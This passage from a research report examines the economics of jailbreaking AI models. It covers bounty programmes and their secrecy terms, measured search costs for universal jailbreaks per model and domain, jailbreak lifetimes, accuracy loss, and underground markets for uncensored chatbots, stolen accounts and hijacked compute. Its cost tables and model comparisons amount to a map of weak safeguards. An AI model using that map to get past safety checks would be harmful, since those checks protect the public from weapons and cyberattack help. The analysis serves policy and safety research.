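To qualify for a bounty, a jailbreak must also reach a threshold, usually 70%, on standard tests. These include getting a model to give instructions for making drugs and weapons, and to reproduce the text of a copyrighted novel. The jailbreak must work on at least one model that isn't from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, whose models 0DIN considers too willing to break the rules.

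The formula has no term for capability gain. Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly in every subject, but only on the most capable and best guarded of ten models. It scores 6.65, slightly less than the patchier jailbreak in the example. Someone who needed that model's abilities would probably pay much more for this jailbreak than for the patchier one, because they could use a weaker model without any jailbreak. A company that wants to test many systems might reasonably prefer the jailbreak that works on more models, so 0DIN's score suits that company better than it suits an attacker.

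### Secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, argue that researchers have no good way to report jailbreaks. They object most strongly to the confidentiality terms. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's agreement makes all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. In software security, by contrast, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor worked on a fix, and could then publish it.

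It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose models have the same weakness. A ban on doing so could leave that developer exposed and reduce what the finder earns. A finder might hope to collect $50,000 from OpenAI and $35,000 from Anthropic for a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. If the first agreement forbids telling the second company, they can earn at most $50,000. The restriction works much like an exclusive sale, but without the higher price Toropov got for exclusivity.

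Some secrecy is reasonable, because a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon could do great harm if it became public before it was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers private, but they want permission to describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a deadline has passed.

Anthropic is already more open in its cyber programme, which lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to the government pressure that followed Fable 5's release. Paying researchers doesn't require permanent secrecy, since Anthropic's security bounty pays for flaws and also lets researchers publish after coordinating with the company. The danger of biological information may explain part of the difference,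 though it hardly justifies a ban on mentioning in general terms that a jailbreak existed.

Their other main complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers often can't see. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate what testers find. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, but he says they still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse to grade the reports.

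The evidence of unfair grading is mixed. In its 2025 challenge, Anthropic announced that someone had found a universal jailbreak and paid two people more than its rules required. But hundreds of people were watching that challenge, and outsiders cannot check how a company grades reports under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's six rewards could mean that its products are robust, which the Effective Altruism Forum post describes as the most likely explanation, or that its reviewers reject good reports.

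Developers without a bounty may not respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of instructions for making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave found that Google had a button for marking an answer as unsafe but nowhere to explain the technique that produced it. They suggest that some companies may prefer not to have a written record of a danger because it could later be used against them in court. That would be hard to prove, and companies could also fail to reply because their safety teams are overworked.

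### What a posted offer says about value

Several governments and brokers may want the same zero-day, but a jailbreak usually has few legal buyers apart from the model's developer, and sometimes none. The developer can therefore pay much less than a report is worth to it, as long as the reward attracts enough people to look for jailbreaks. The reported bypass of Fable 5 probably cost Anthropic far more than all the bounties in the table combined. Anthropic's $35,000 offer for a universal biology jailbreak is only a minimum estimate of what that jailbreak is worth to the company.

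The offers are even weaker evidence of what a jailbreak is worth to someone who would misuse it. OpenAI's $50,000 happens to be close to what Hacking Team paid for a Flash exploit, but Hacking Team was buying months of access to other people's computers, while OpenAI is buying the chance to repair its own product. OpenAI would gain from the repair even if no criminal would have paid for the jailbreak.

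Rising prices are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's top offer more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI's doubled in one step. Better safeguards may have made universal jailbreaks harder to find, or more capable models may have made them more dangerous. The companies may also have more money. No one can separate these causes unless the companies publish how many people tried at each price and how many succeeded.

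A developer's offer sets a minimum price for a finder. Someone in OpenAI's programme with a jailbreak that meets its test has little reason to sell to a stranger for less than $50,000, especially when the sale could be illegal. But this minimum applies only to a small group working in one domain. Anthropic offers public credit but no money for a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, so even a few hundred dollars from a criminal would be more than the developer pays.

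## Experiments on the cost, lifetime and usefulness of jailbreaks

With the right software, a buyer can find jailbreaks for some models for less than a few hundred dollars, so even that price may be too high. Other models have withstood thousands of dollars' worth of the same attacks. Researchers have measured these search costs and tested how well jailbroken models work, but they know much less about how long jailbreaks last.

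### What it costs to find one

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They did the work for FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave leads. They assembled 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

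The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Running every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers began with eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of these were tested on another 24, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75%. Automated graders judged success. People checked 600 of the answers and found that the graders had missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly accepted about 2% of failures, so the study probably undercounts jailbreaks.

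The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Skill therefore raised the success rate from about 6% to 77% for Grok and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the previous models from the same two companies.

The random search cost about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak and will want to know that it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one. They assumed the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100.

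| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The two measures can differ a lot. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, against $206 in the table. The higher figure includes the cost of confirming that the jailbreak works and gives less credit for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay more still, from $719 to $954 for Grok and from $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption the researchers tried.

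An entry of "over $14,200" means that the search found no combination that worked. If a fraction q of all possible combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is about e^(−1000q), which drops below 5% once q exceeds 0.003. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that at most about one combination in 333 works. An attacker would then have to test at least 333 on average, and $14,200 is the estimated cost of such a search. A lucky attacker could pay less, and the search would never succeed if no combination works.

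The bound is also the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, because it depends on the size of the experiment. It therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is better defended than Grok in biology. It also doesn't cover attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because they cost more to run, although they can work particularly well against strongly guarded models.

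FAR.AI warns that these figures are not market prices. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include only the charges for using the models. Anyone else would have to build the tools or hire someone who had, and a seller could charge for that work. The Grok and Gemini jailbreaks in the table cost $102 to $581 to find, so an attacker with the tools would have little reason to pay much more than $600 for any of them. The $300 search cost used to illustrate the pricing formula was therefore realistic.

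### Expert time

GPT-5.6 Sol is less secure than FAR.AI's result might suggest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that a universal jailbreak had got it to help with cyberattacks. They may mean one of those described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which came out a few days before FAR.AI tested the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing. Developing one often took only hours, and some got the model to carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits.

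Unlike a real attacker, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see at once whether a classifier had flagged them. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the testers reported, so FAR.AI was testing safeguards that had already been strengthened against those jailbreaks. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The UK AI Security Institute's earlier work shows how much the time needed to find a jailbreak can vary. Its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The table combines the report's figures with those that the institute's Xander Davies gave in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*.

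| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biology | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Ablon's estimate for a zero-day implies a labour cost of about $575 a day. At that rate, seven hours of an expert's time would cost about $500, roughly a sixtieth of the $29,900 she estimated for finding a software flaw and building an exploit. Ten minutes would cost about $12. These figures exclude the years it takes to become an expert. Contestants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total and produced one clear universal jailbreak. The safeguards and tests were different, but the gap suggests that a few skilled people can supply jailbreaks far more cheaply than everyone else.

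More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Using results from a public attack contest, the institute found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The developer's effort on safeguards mattered more. A developer could therefore release a very capable model with weak safeguards. Jailbreaks of that model would be valuable to attackers but would sell for little, because buyers could easily find their own.

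### How long a jailbreak lasts

The evidence on how long jailbreaks last consists mostly of single cases, with nothing comparable to RAND's records of 207 exploits over fourteen years. A jailbreak's lifetime is the time before the developer notices it plus the time the developer then takes to block it. Only the second period is at all visible to outsiders.

Developers can fix weaknesses quickly when they have a strong reason to. On June 30, 2026, 18 days after the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic had by then dealt with the jailbreak that prompted them. OpenAI gave four private testing firms access to GPT-5.6 from June 3 and says it had addressed all their findings before the July launch, so no fix took much more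 than a month. A jailbreak that would earn its owner $1 million a year earns about $49,000 if it lasts 18 days.

These are probably among the faster cases, because Anthropic could not sell its best model until it had a fix and OpenAI was preparing a launch. By contrast, xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report. A jailbreak that nobody reports may last even longer.

Blocking one jailbreak prompt often leaves variants of the same technique working. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact public prompts, and the adapted versions still broke two leading models hundreds of times. The UK institute similarly found new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in each round, even as OpenAI fixed the earlier ones.

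A new model can stop jailbreaks in some domains but not in others. The FAR.AI tester's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A customer who bought a biology jailbreak for Grok 4.3 would have lost it with the upgrade, while a customer who bought one for another domain might have noticed no change.

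All this favours sellers who can keep supplying replacements. Hacking Team had just bought a Flash exploit from Toropov when Adobe fixed the flaw it used. He was able to give the company a new one because he had others. An expert who needs only hours to find another jailbreak could routinely promise replacements. Customers would then pay for continued access and care less about how long any single prompt lasts.

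### Does one jailbreak work on several models?

A jailbreak that works on several developers' models has more potential buyers and stays useful after one developer fixes it. FAR.AI's results give a rough idea of how common such jailbreaks are. Of the tester's 500 combinations, none of them tailored to either model, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 combinations, and at most 231, worked on both models, though not always in the same domain.

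None of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In this experiment, jailbreaks carried over between the weakly guarded models, where they were cheap to find anyway. A jailbreak that broke all four models would be worth far more. The study's 1,500 attempts produced none, but they can't show more precisely how rare such jailbreaks are.

### Do jailbroken models answer less well?

Getting past a model's safeguards can make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, whose answers they could check. They then jailbroke the models and counted the correct answers. If A is the model's accuracy without any safeguards, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, then

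jailbreak tax = (A − J) / A

Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. They tested eight kinds of attack on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some attacks cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it.

The jailbreak tax has shrunk as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from professional testers and bounty hunters, on five Claude models, using science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every test. The researchers work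 at Anthropic, which might prefer to find a large tax, and they advise developers not to rely on one when arguing that a model is safe.

An average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to what a buyer would get, because most of the 28 almost never got past Anthropic's classifiers. Among those that often did, some reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But the strongest automated attack, of a kind that FAR.AI's study excluded, got 92 to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A buyer who could choose would pay for that attack rather than any of the others.

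The effect of jailbreaks on performance is harder to judge for long tasks. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average performance loss of 40%. OpenAI found almost no loss with the best jailbreak from its search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour). With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with that jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI reported only its best jailbreak and Zhu and colleagues averaged over several.

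When OpenAI's safeguards were switched on, the model solved only 10.0% of the tasks with the same jailbreak, and none after further fixes. Safeguards have many chances to stop a long task. If a jailbreak gets past them 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 13% chance of getting through all 200 steps of a task. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%. FAR.AI tested its universal jailbreaks only on chat answers, so some might be of little use for running a cyberattack from start to finish.

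Even a small tax can remove much of a jailbreak's value, because buyers pay for the improvement over a model they could use freely. Suppose a hosted model solves 80% of a buyer's tasks and a free one solves 70%. A tax of 7.7% lowers the hosted model's score to about 74% and removes more than half of its advantage. A tax of 33.1% would lower it to about 54%, and the buyer would do better with the free model.

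### Substitutes

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute, since their users can remove the safeguards themselves. Davies said they were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than hosted models. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write harmful test questions and sample answers. They also chose open-weight models to rate the questions because hosted ones often refused.

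The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data from 2025, estimated that open-weight models lag the best hosted models by four to eight months. The gap may have changed since, and it may differ between general ability and hacking or biology. But a lag of this size limits what a jailbreak can be worth, even if the developer never fixes it.

Suppose a jailbreak brings its owner $1 million a year at first, and the benefit shrinks steadily to nothing over six months as open-weight models catch up. Its total value is about $250,000, compared with about $4.1 million for a software flaw that brings in a steady $1 million a year and lasts seven years on average. If the developer also fixes the jailbreak after a month on average, its value falls to about $69,000. Open-weight models then make less difference, because the developer will probably block the jailbreak before they catch up.

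A stronger hosted model reopens the gap, but the owner then needs a jailbreak that works on the new model. Demand for jailbreaks should therefore peak soon after a major release.

A weakly guarded hosted model is a substitute too. FAR.AI's results suggest that people refused by Fable 5 could use Grok 4.5 instead in most domains, for a few hundred dollars or less. Only a buyer who needed something Grok couldn't do would have reason to pay for a jailbreak of Fable 5. Biology is an exception, because FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. That may help explain why developers have to offer so much for biology jailbreaks.

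Security professionals have a legal alternative to buying jailbreaks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to defenders, answered 95% of requests involving advanced cybersecurity work in testing, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that tests its clients' defences has little reason to buy a jailbreak if it can get this model by applying. Such programmes draw away some of the customers who could pay most and would rather stay within the law. The remaining buyers are those who can't pass the checks or don't want to reveal what they are doing.

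### Costs outside the laboratory

FAR.AI's estimates leave out the risk that a developer will notice the search. If finding a jailbreak for a well-guarded model means testing at least 333 combinations on eight requests each, the attacker has to send at least 2,664 harmful requests. If the developer bans each account after 50 of them, the attacker needs more than 50 accounts. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and may restrict an account, ask its owner to apply for vetted access, or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also label each request with a code for the person who sent it, which lets OpenAI act against that person without cutting off the whole business.

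Finders also take a legal risk, even if they mean to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' rules. The protection that companies promise to security researchers may not apply, because many of their programmes exclude jailbreaks. Someone who sells a jailbreak to a criminal takes a greater risk and would want the price to cover it.

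Like the contestants in Anthropic's challenge, FAR.AI's testers had automated graders to judge the answers, which real attackers would not have. The graders used lists of the information a harmful answer should contain, and building those lists required a jailbroken model and a lot of work.

Other omissions make the estimates too high. Random search is a poor way to find jailbreaks, as the tester's results show, and some attackers will start from a jailbreak a friend shared. Account bans also affect people unequally. A researcher working under their own name could lose an account they need for their job, while someone with throwaway accounts loses only the few dollars each one cost.

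## Observations of criminal markets for jailbreaks and AI access

Criminals trade four AI products on forums and messaging channels: jailbreak prompts, subscriptions to "uncensored" chatbots, stolen accounts with the big AI developers, and computing power hijacked from companies. Sellers often give the prompts away. The customers researchers have counted were using the chatbots or stolen and fraudulent accounts.

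| Product | What the buyer gets | Prices seen in 2026 | Who pays to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Text to use on the buyer's own account | Free or "low-cost" | The buyer |
| "Uncensored" chatbot | A service that claims to answer any request | Mostly $8 to $100 a month, sometimes up to $700 | Usually the seller |
| Stolen or fraudulent account | A leading model with its safeguards still on | 3% to 30% of the official price | The account's owner, or a company that gave away free credits |
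| Hijacked computing power | Heavy use of leading models | About $60 a month | The company that owns the cloud account |

These are mostly asking prices, and most of them come from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe.

### The first services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of the trade in malicious AI services. It examined 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering ChatGPT's release in November 2022 through October 2023. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious AI service. They covered 14 services from 11 sellers, with prices from about $5 to $199 a month. The study also found 198 free chatbots of the same kind on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on another company's model.

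The services that researchers could examine relied on other developers' models. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT ran on older OpenAI models, and FreedomGPT apparently used an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Services that relied on a jailbreak prompt were often cheaper than those that used an altered model.

WormGPT, the best-known service, charged €109 a month. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments made to its cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023, totaling $28,325. They had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, so some of that revenue may have come from other customers the seller cheated.

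The services that did work weren't very good at writing attack code. According to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of the study, the researchers asked nine services for code to attack a call-centre system with known flaws. The services produced 22 programs that ran, but none did any damage. Against a deliberately insecure training website, 7 of 39 programs succeeded, but not through the flaws the researchers had specified.

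By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they depended on, and two when their websites shut down. But 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so counting listings can greatly overstate what is for sale.

### Jailbreak prompts

Advertisements for jailbreak prompts had become common by 2026. *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026) reports an analysis by the Russian company RED Security of more than 700,000 listings from October 2025 to October 2026. Jailbreak prompts made up 22% of the advertisements, just behind deepfakes at 25%. RED Security estimated that demand for AI tools for attacks and fraud had grown about fivefold in a year. DeepSeek was the most popular target because criminals consider it cheap and fairly easy to jailbreak. If they are right, much of the trade is in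 jailbreaks that buyers could easily find themselves. The count does not measure how many of the prompts sold.

There is much less evidence of a market for jailbreaks of the most capable models. The security company ZeroFox had found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Anthropic's Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5 by June 16, 2026, according to its *Flash Report*. The company did find someone who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every other major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. A forum user said that Telegram channels and bots were selling prompts cheaply.

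The lack of offers for Fable 5 is weak evidence, because people had only three days to attack the model before Anthropic suspended it. On June 10, the day after its public release, a forum user claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics and shared the complete jailbreak for free, with a demonstration. ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify such information.

The best evidence on how long traded prompts last comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added threads up to July 2026. Since late 2024, forum members have complained that jailbreaks are hard to find and usually work for only a few days or a week.

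A jailbreak that lasts a week on average and would earn its owner $10,000 a year is worth about $190 under the pricing formula. But the forum members were describing prompts that many people had seen, and a prompt that its finder keeps private may last longer.

### "Uncensored" chatbots

In August 2026 someone advertised a chatbot called Luciferus on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that its three plans cost $35, $55 and $75 a month in the advertisement, but about 37% less on the service's own website ($22, $34.75 and $47.14). The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but the security company Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Sophos used the cheapest plan to ask the chatbot for a program that would give an attacker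 remote control of a computer. The chatbot supplied code, which Sophos did not run.

Other sellers charge from a few dollars to several hundred. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) summarises research by the security company Trellix. MessiahGPT gives new users 50 free requests and then charges from $8 a month. APEX AI, which its seller says can plan an attack from start to finish, costs $100 a month. Trellix could not fully confirm either seller's claims.

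Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that experts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one such service. They found an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. It mostly retold public articles on cybersecurity. The advertisements had promised automatic scanning of targets and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed.

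More than 4,000 people had registered for this service, and about 200, or 5%, had paid. Positive Technologies found that services of this kind sell for $60 to $700. If each customer paid once at a price in that range, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000.

Buyers can learn very little about a criminal AI service from its brand name. WormGPT's creator shut it down in 2023, but other sellers now use the name for chatbots that share no code with the original, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Many of these chatbots pass their customers' requests to a model such as Grok. Google found that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models, although its sellers claim it runs on its own private system, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports.

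### Stolen accounts

Someone who buys a stolen account gets a leading model at a fraction of its price, but the developer's safeguards still apply. The popularity of these accounts suggests that many customers care more about cheap access than about getting answers the safeguards would block.

TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* describes an early count by the security company eSentire, which found criminals selling more than 400 AI account credentials a day, for as little as $15. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, spoke to the *Financial Times* about a growing underground economy. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports discounts of up to 97%, which would cut the price of the most expensive ChatGPT or Claude subscription from $200 a month to $6. Developers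 ban accounts they catch being misused, so some sellers promise a free replacement.

Criminals get many of these accounts by infecting computers with malware that copies the session tokens that keep users logged in. A buyer can then enter an account without a password. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft.

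Other sellers open new accounts in bulk to collect free credits. A reseller called Poison Claude used the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives to new customers. It charged 5 to 15% of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. The operators made a configuration mistake that let Okta see the service had nearly 900 active users. Startup programmes offer larger credits, and Google gives some AI startups up to $350,000.

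Many of these customers probably aren't planning attacks. American developers don't offer their leading models in China, and Okta thinks it highly probable that people there use the resellers to get around the restriction. ITPro reports that the Chinese-language offers are larger and more numerous than the English ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study of unofficial resellers, describes similar demand from researchers and students who can't get official access or can't afford it.

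Some criminals buy accounts wholesale. Antipov reports that a bot on one forum buys stolen Claude sessions and prices them by subscription plan and remaining allowance. A bot can do this because both are easy to check. Buying jailbreaks would be much harder to automate because nobody can look up how long a jailbreak will keep working.

### Hijacked computing power

Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts and use them to run AI models at the companies' expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of these cases the attackers switched on AI services the victim had never used. Some victims incurred charges of more than $100,000 in a day. In one case the attackers made over 500,000 requests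 in less than eight hours.

Some attackers use the stolen access themselves, and others pool it and resell it. One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a single victim bore almost $1 million in costs. Covering those costs would have taken more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions. The price therefore reflects how cheaply criminals can steal computing power and is not evidence of what customers would pay if they had to cover its cost.

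This trade has a close precedent in criminals mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers, a comparison Business Standard (2026) makes in reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike. The same break-in can now yield either cryptocurrency or AI access, but attackers don't always need to break in. For example, Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that took over unprotected AI systems and sold access through an online shop. Hultquist also told the *Financial Times* that some groups, including state-backed ones, install their own models on victims' servers.

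### Why sellers offer a service

The forum user Trim gave away jailbreaks and then built a product on them. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), which covers research by the security company Cato Networks, reports that on March 31, 2026, Trim posted a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude. By June 21, Trim had returned to the same forum with a platform that scans websites for flaws and writes a report. It combines a jailbroken Claude model with a Chinese model and 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and named partners who would help make money from the platform. Mascellino's account does not show that anyone has paid for it yet.

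Trim had bought access to Claude from a Telegram reseller for $4. At that price, the 50 or so accounts that an attacker might lose while searching for a jailbreak of a well-guarded model would cost about $200. The trade in stolen accounts weakens account bans, one of the developers' main defences. It also hides the attacker, because the account belongs to somebody else.

Selling a jailbreak as a service keeps the prompt hidden from customers and lets the seller quietly replace it when the model's developer blocks it. Customers who pay by the month also risk little if the service stops working, which matters because a typical jailbreak lasts a week.

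A seller who uses an open-weight model doesn't have to replace jailbreaks, because no developer can restore the safeguards. Markovic says this is why services like Luciferus last longer than jailbroken versions of ChatGPT or Claude. But members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied found the models they could run themselves slower and much less useful than the leading hosted models, which are some months ahead.

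Jailbreaks may not be the only reason for this shift to services, since criminals were used to buying services long before they wanted AI. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar change in older forms of cybercrime. Attack tools were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. Producers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service.

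### How fraud and resale affect prices

Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and received seven. The three sellers that took their money and sent nothing included the most expensive in the study, BLACKHATGPT, at $199 a month. A buyer who expects to lose three payments in ten should offer no more than 70% of what a reliable service is worth. This lower price hurts honest sellers most, as in the market for "lemons".

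Sellers try to overcome this distrust with free samples, such as MessiahGPT's 50 requests, and with replacement guarantees. Toropov also replaced an exploit for free, but a replacement account costs its seller only a few dollars.

Hughes and colleagues found that obvious scams, mostly fake offers of Claude access or upgrades, increased after Claude became popular among forum members for programming in early 2026. Sellers can also cheat more subtly by charging for a leading model and supplying a cheaper one, and few buyers can tell from the answers which model wrote them. *Real Money, Fake Models* examines deceptive claims of this kind.

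Customers' requests pass through the resellers' systems, and ITPro notes that resellers can also sell the requests and answers as training material for other models. This extra income lets them charge less. Customers who use such a service to plan a crime take a risk, because the reseller then has a record of it.

Competition pushes prices down further because sellers of stolen access pay almost nothing for computing. In 2023, the seller of EscapeGPT advertised it as better and much cheaper than WormGPT. Rapid7 warns that prices in this market are only indicative because takedowns, fraud and rebranding make them so volatile. At the low end of the market, criminals often still use free tools and stolen accounts by default.

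### How useful criminals find these products

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the underground market for AI tools "matured in 2025" and had made it easier for less skilled criminals to get started. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of this. Most forum discussion of "uncensored" chatbots consisted of requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the code didn't work without expert help. Interest in these products has declined since early 2024, as forum members have turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

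After one much-publicised service closed, people who said they had developed it wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. Skilled forum members mostly used ordinary chatbots for ordinary programming, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

Google's researchers described what sellers offer, while Hughes and colleagues looked for satisfied customers. Both could be right if the number of products has grown faster than their usefulness. The leaked service fits that explanation, since it had 200 paying customers but claimed features that did not exist. So does a caveat in Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which lists AI tools on sale in 2026 but notes that Sophos had not checked whether they worked as sellers claimed.

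Security companies have a commercial reason to take sellers' claims seriously. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, are openly critical of the AI industry's claims about its products, which makes their finding that safeguards do hinder criminals more persuasive. They admit that this is a surprising result for a critical paper. They suggest that researchers could measure the effect by tracking the prices of services that depend on getting around safeguards. In 2023, for example, one forum seller charged $1 for each fake nude image.

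The forum study covers only places that anyone can join. Criminals with a reliable jailbreak have good reason not to discuss it there, and some have moved to private channels. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a new criminal method works, other people usually start selling guides and tools for it, and they found few of these. This is a strong argument about cheap jailbreaks for the mass market, but a much weaker one about a universal jailbreak that an expert sells to a few trusted customers.

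### Comparison with criminal sales of exploits

Subscribing to APEX AI for 25 years would cost a criminal $30,000, the low end of Ablon's black-market prices for a Flash exploit. WormGPT's total known revenue was less than the price of one such exploit.

Each use of an exploit puts it at risk, so its seller usually wants few customers and charges them a lot. Someone who rents out an open-weight model can advertise to everybody and charge little, since additional customers require only more computing power and don't make the model stop working. Rapid7 reports that professional AI systems can cost thousands of dollars. But their buyers are paying for reliability and for connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits.

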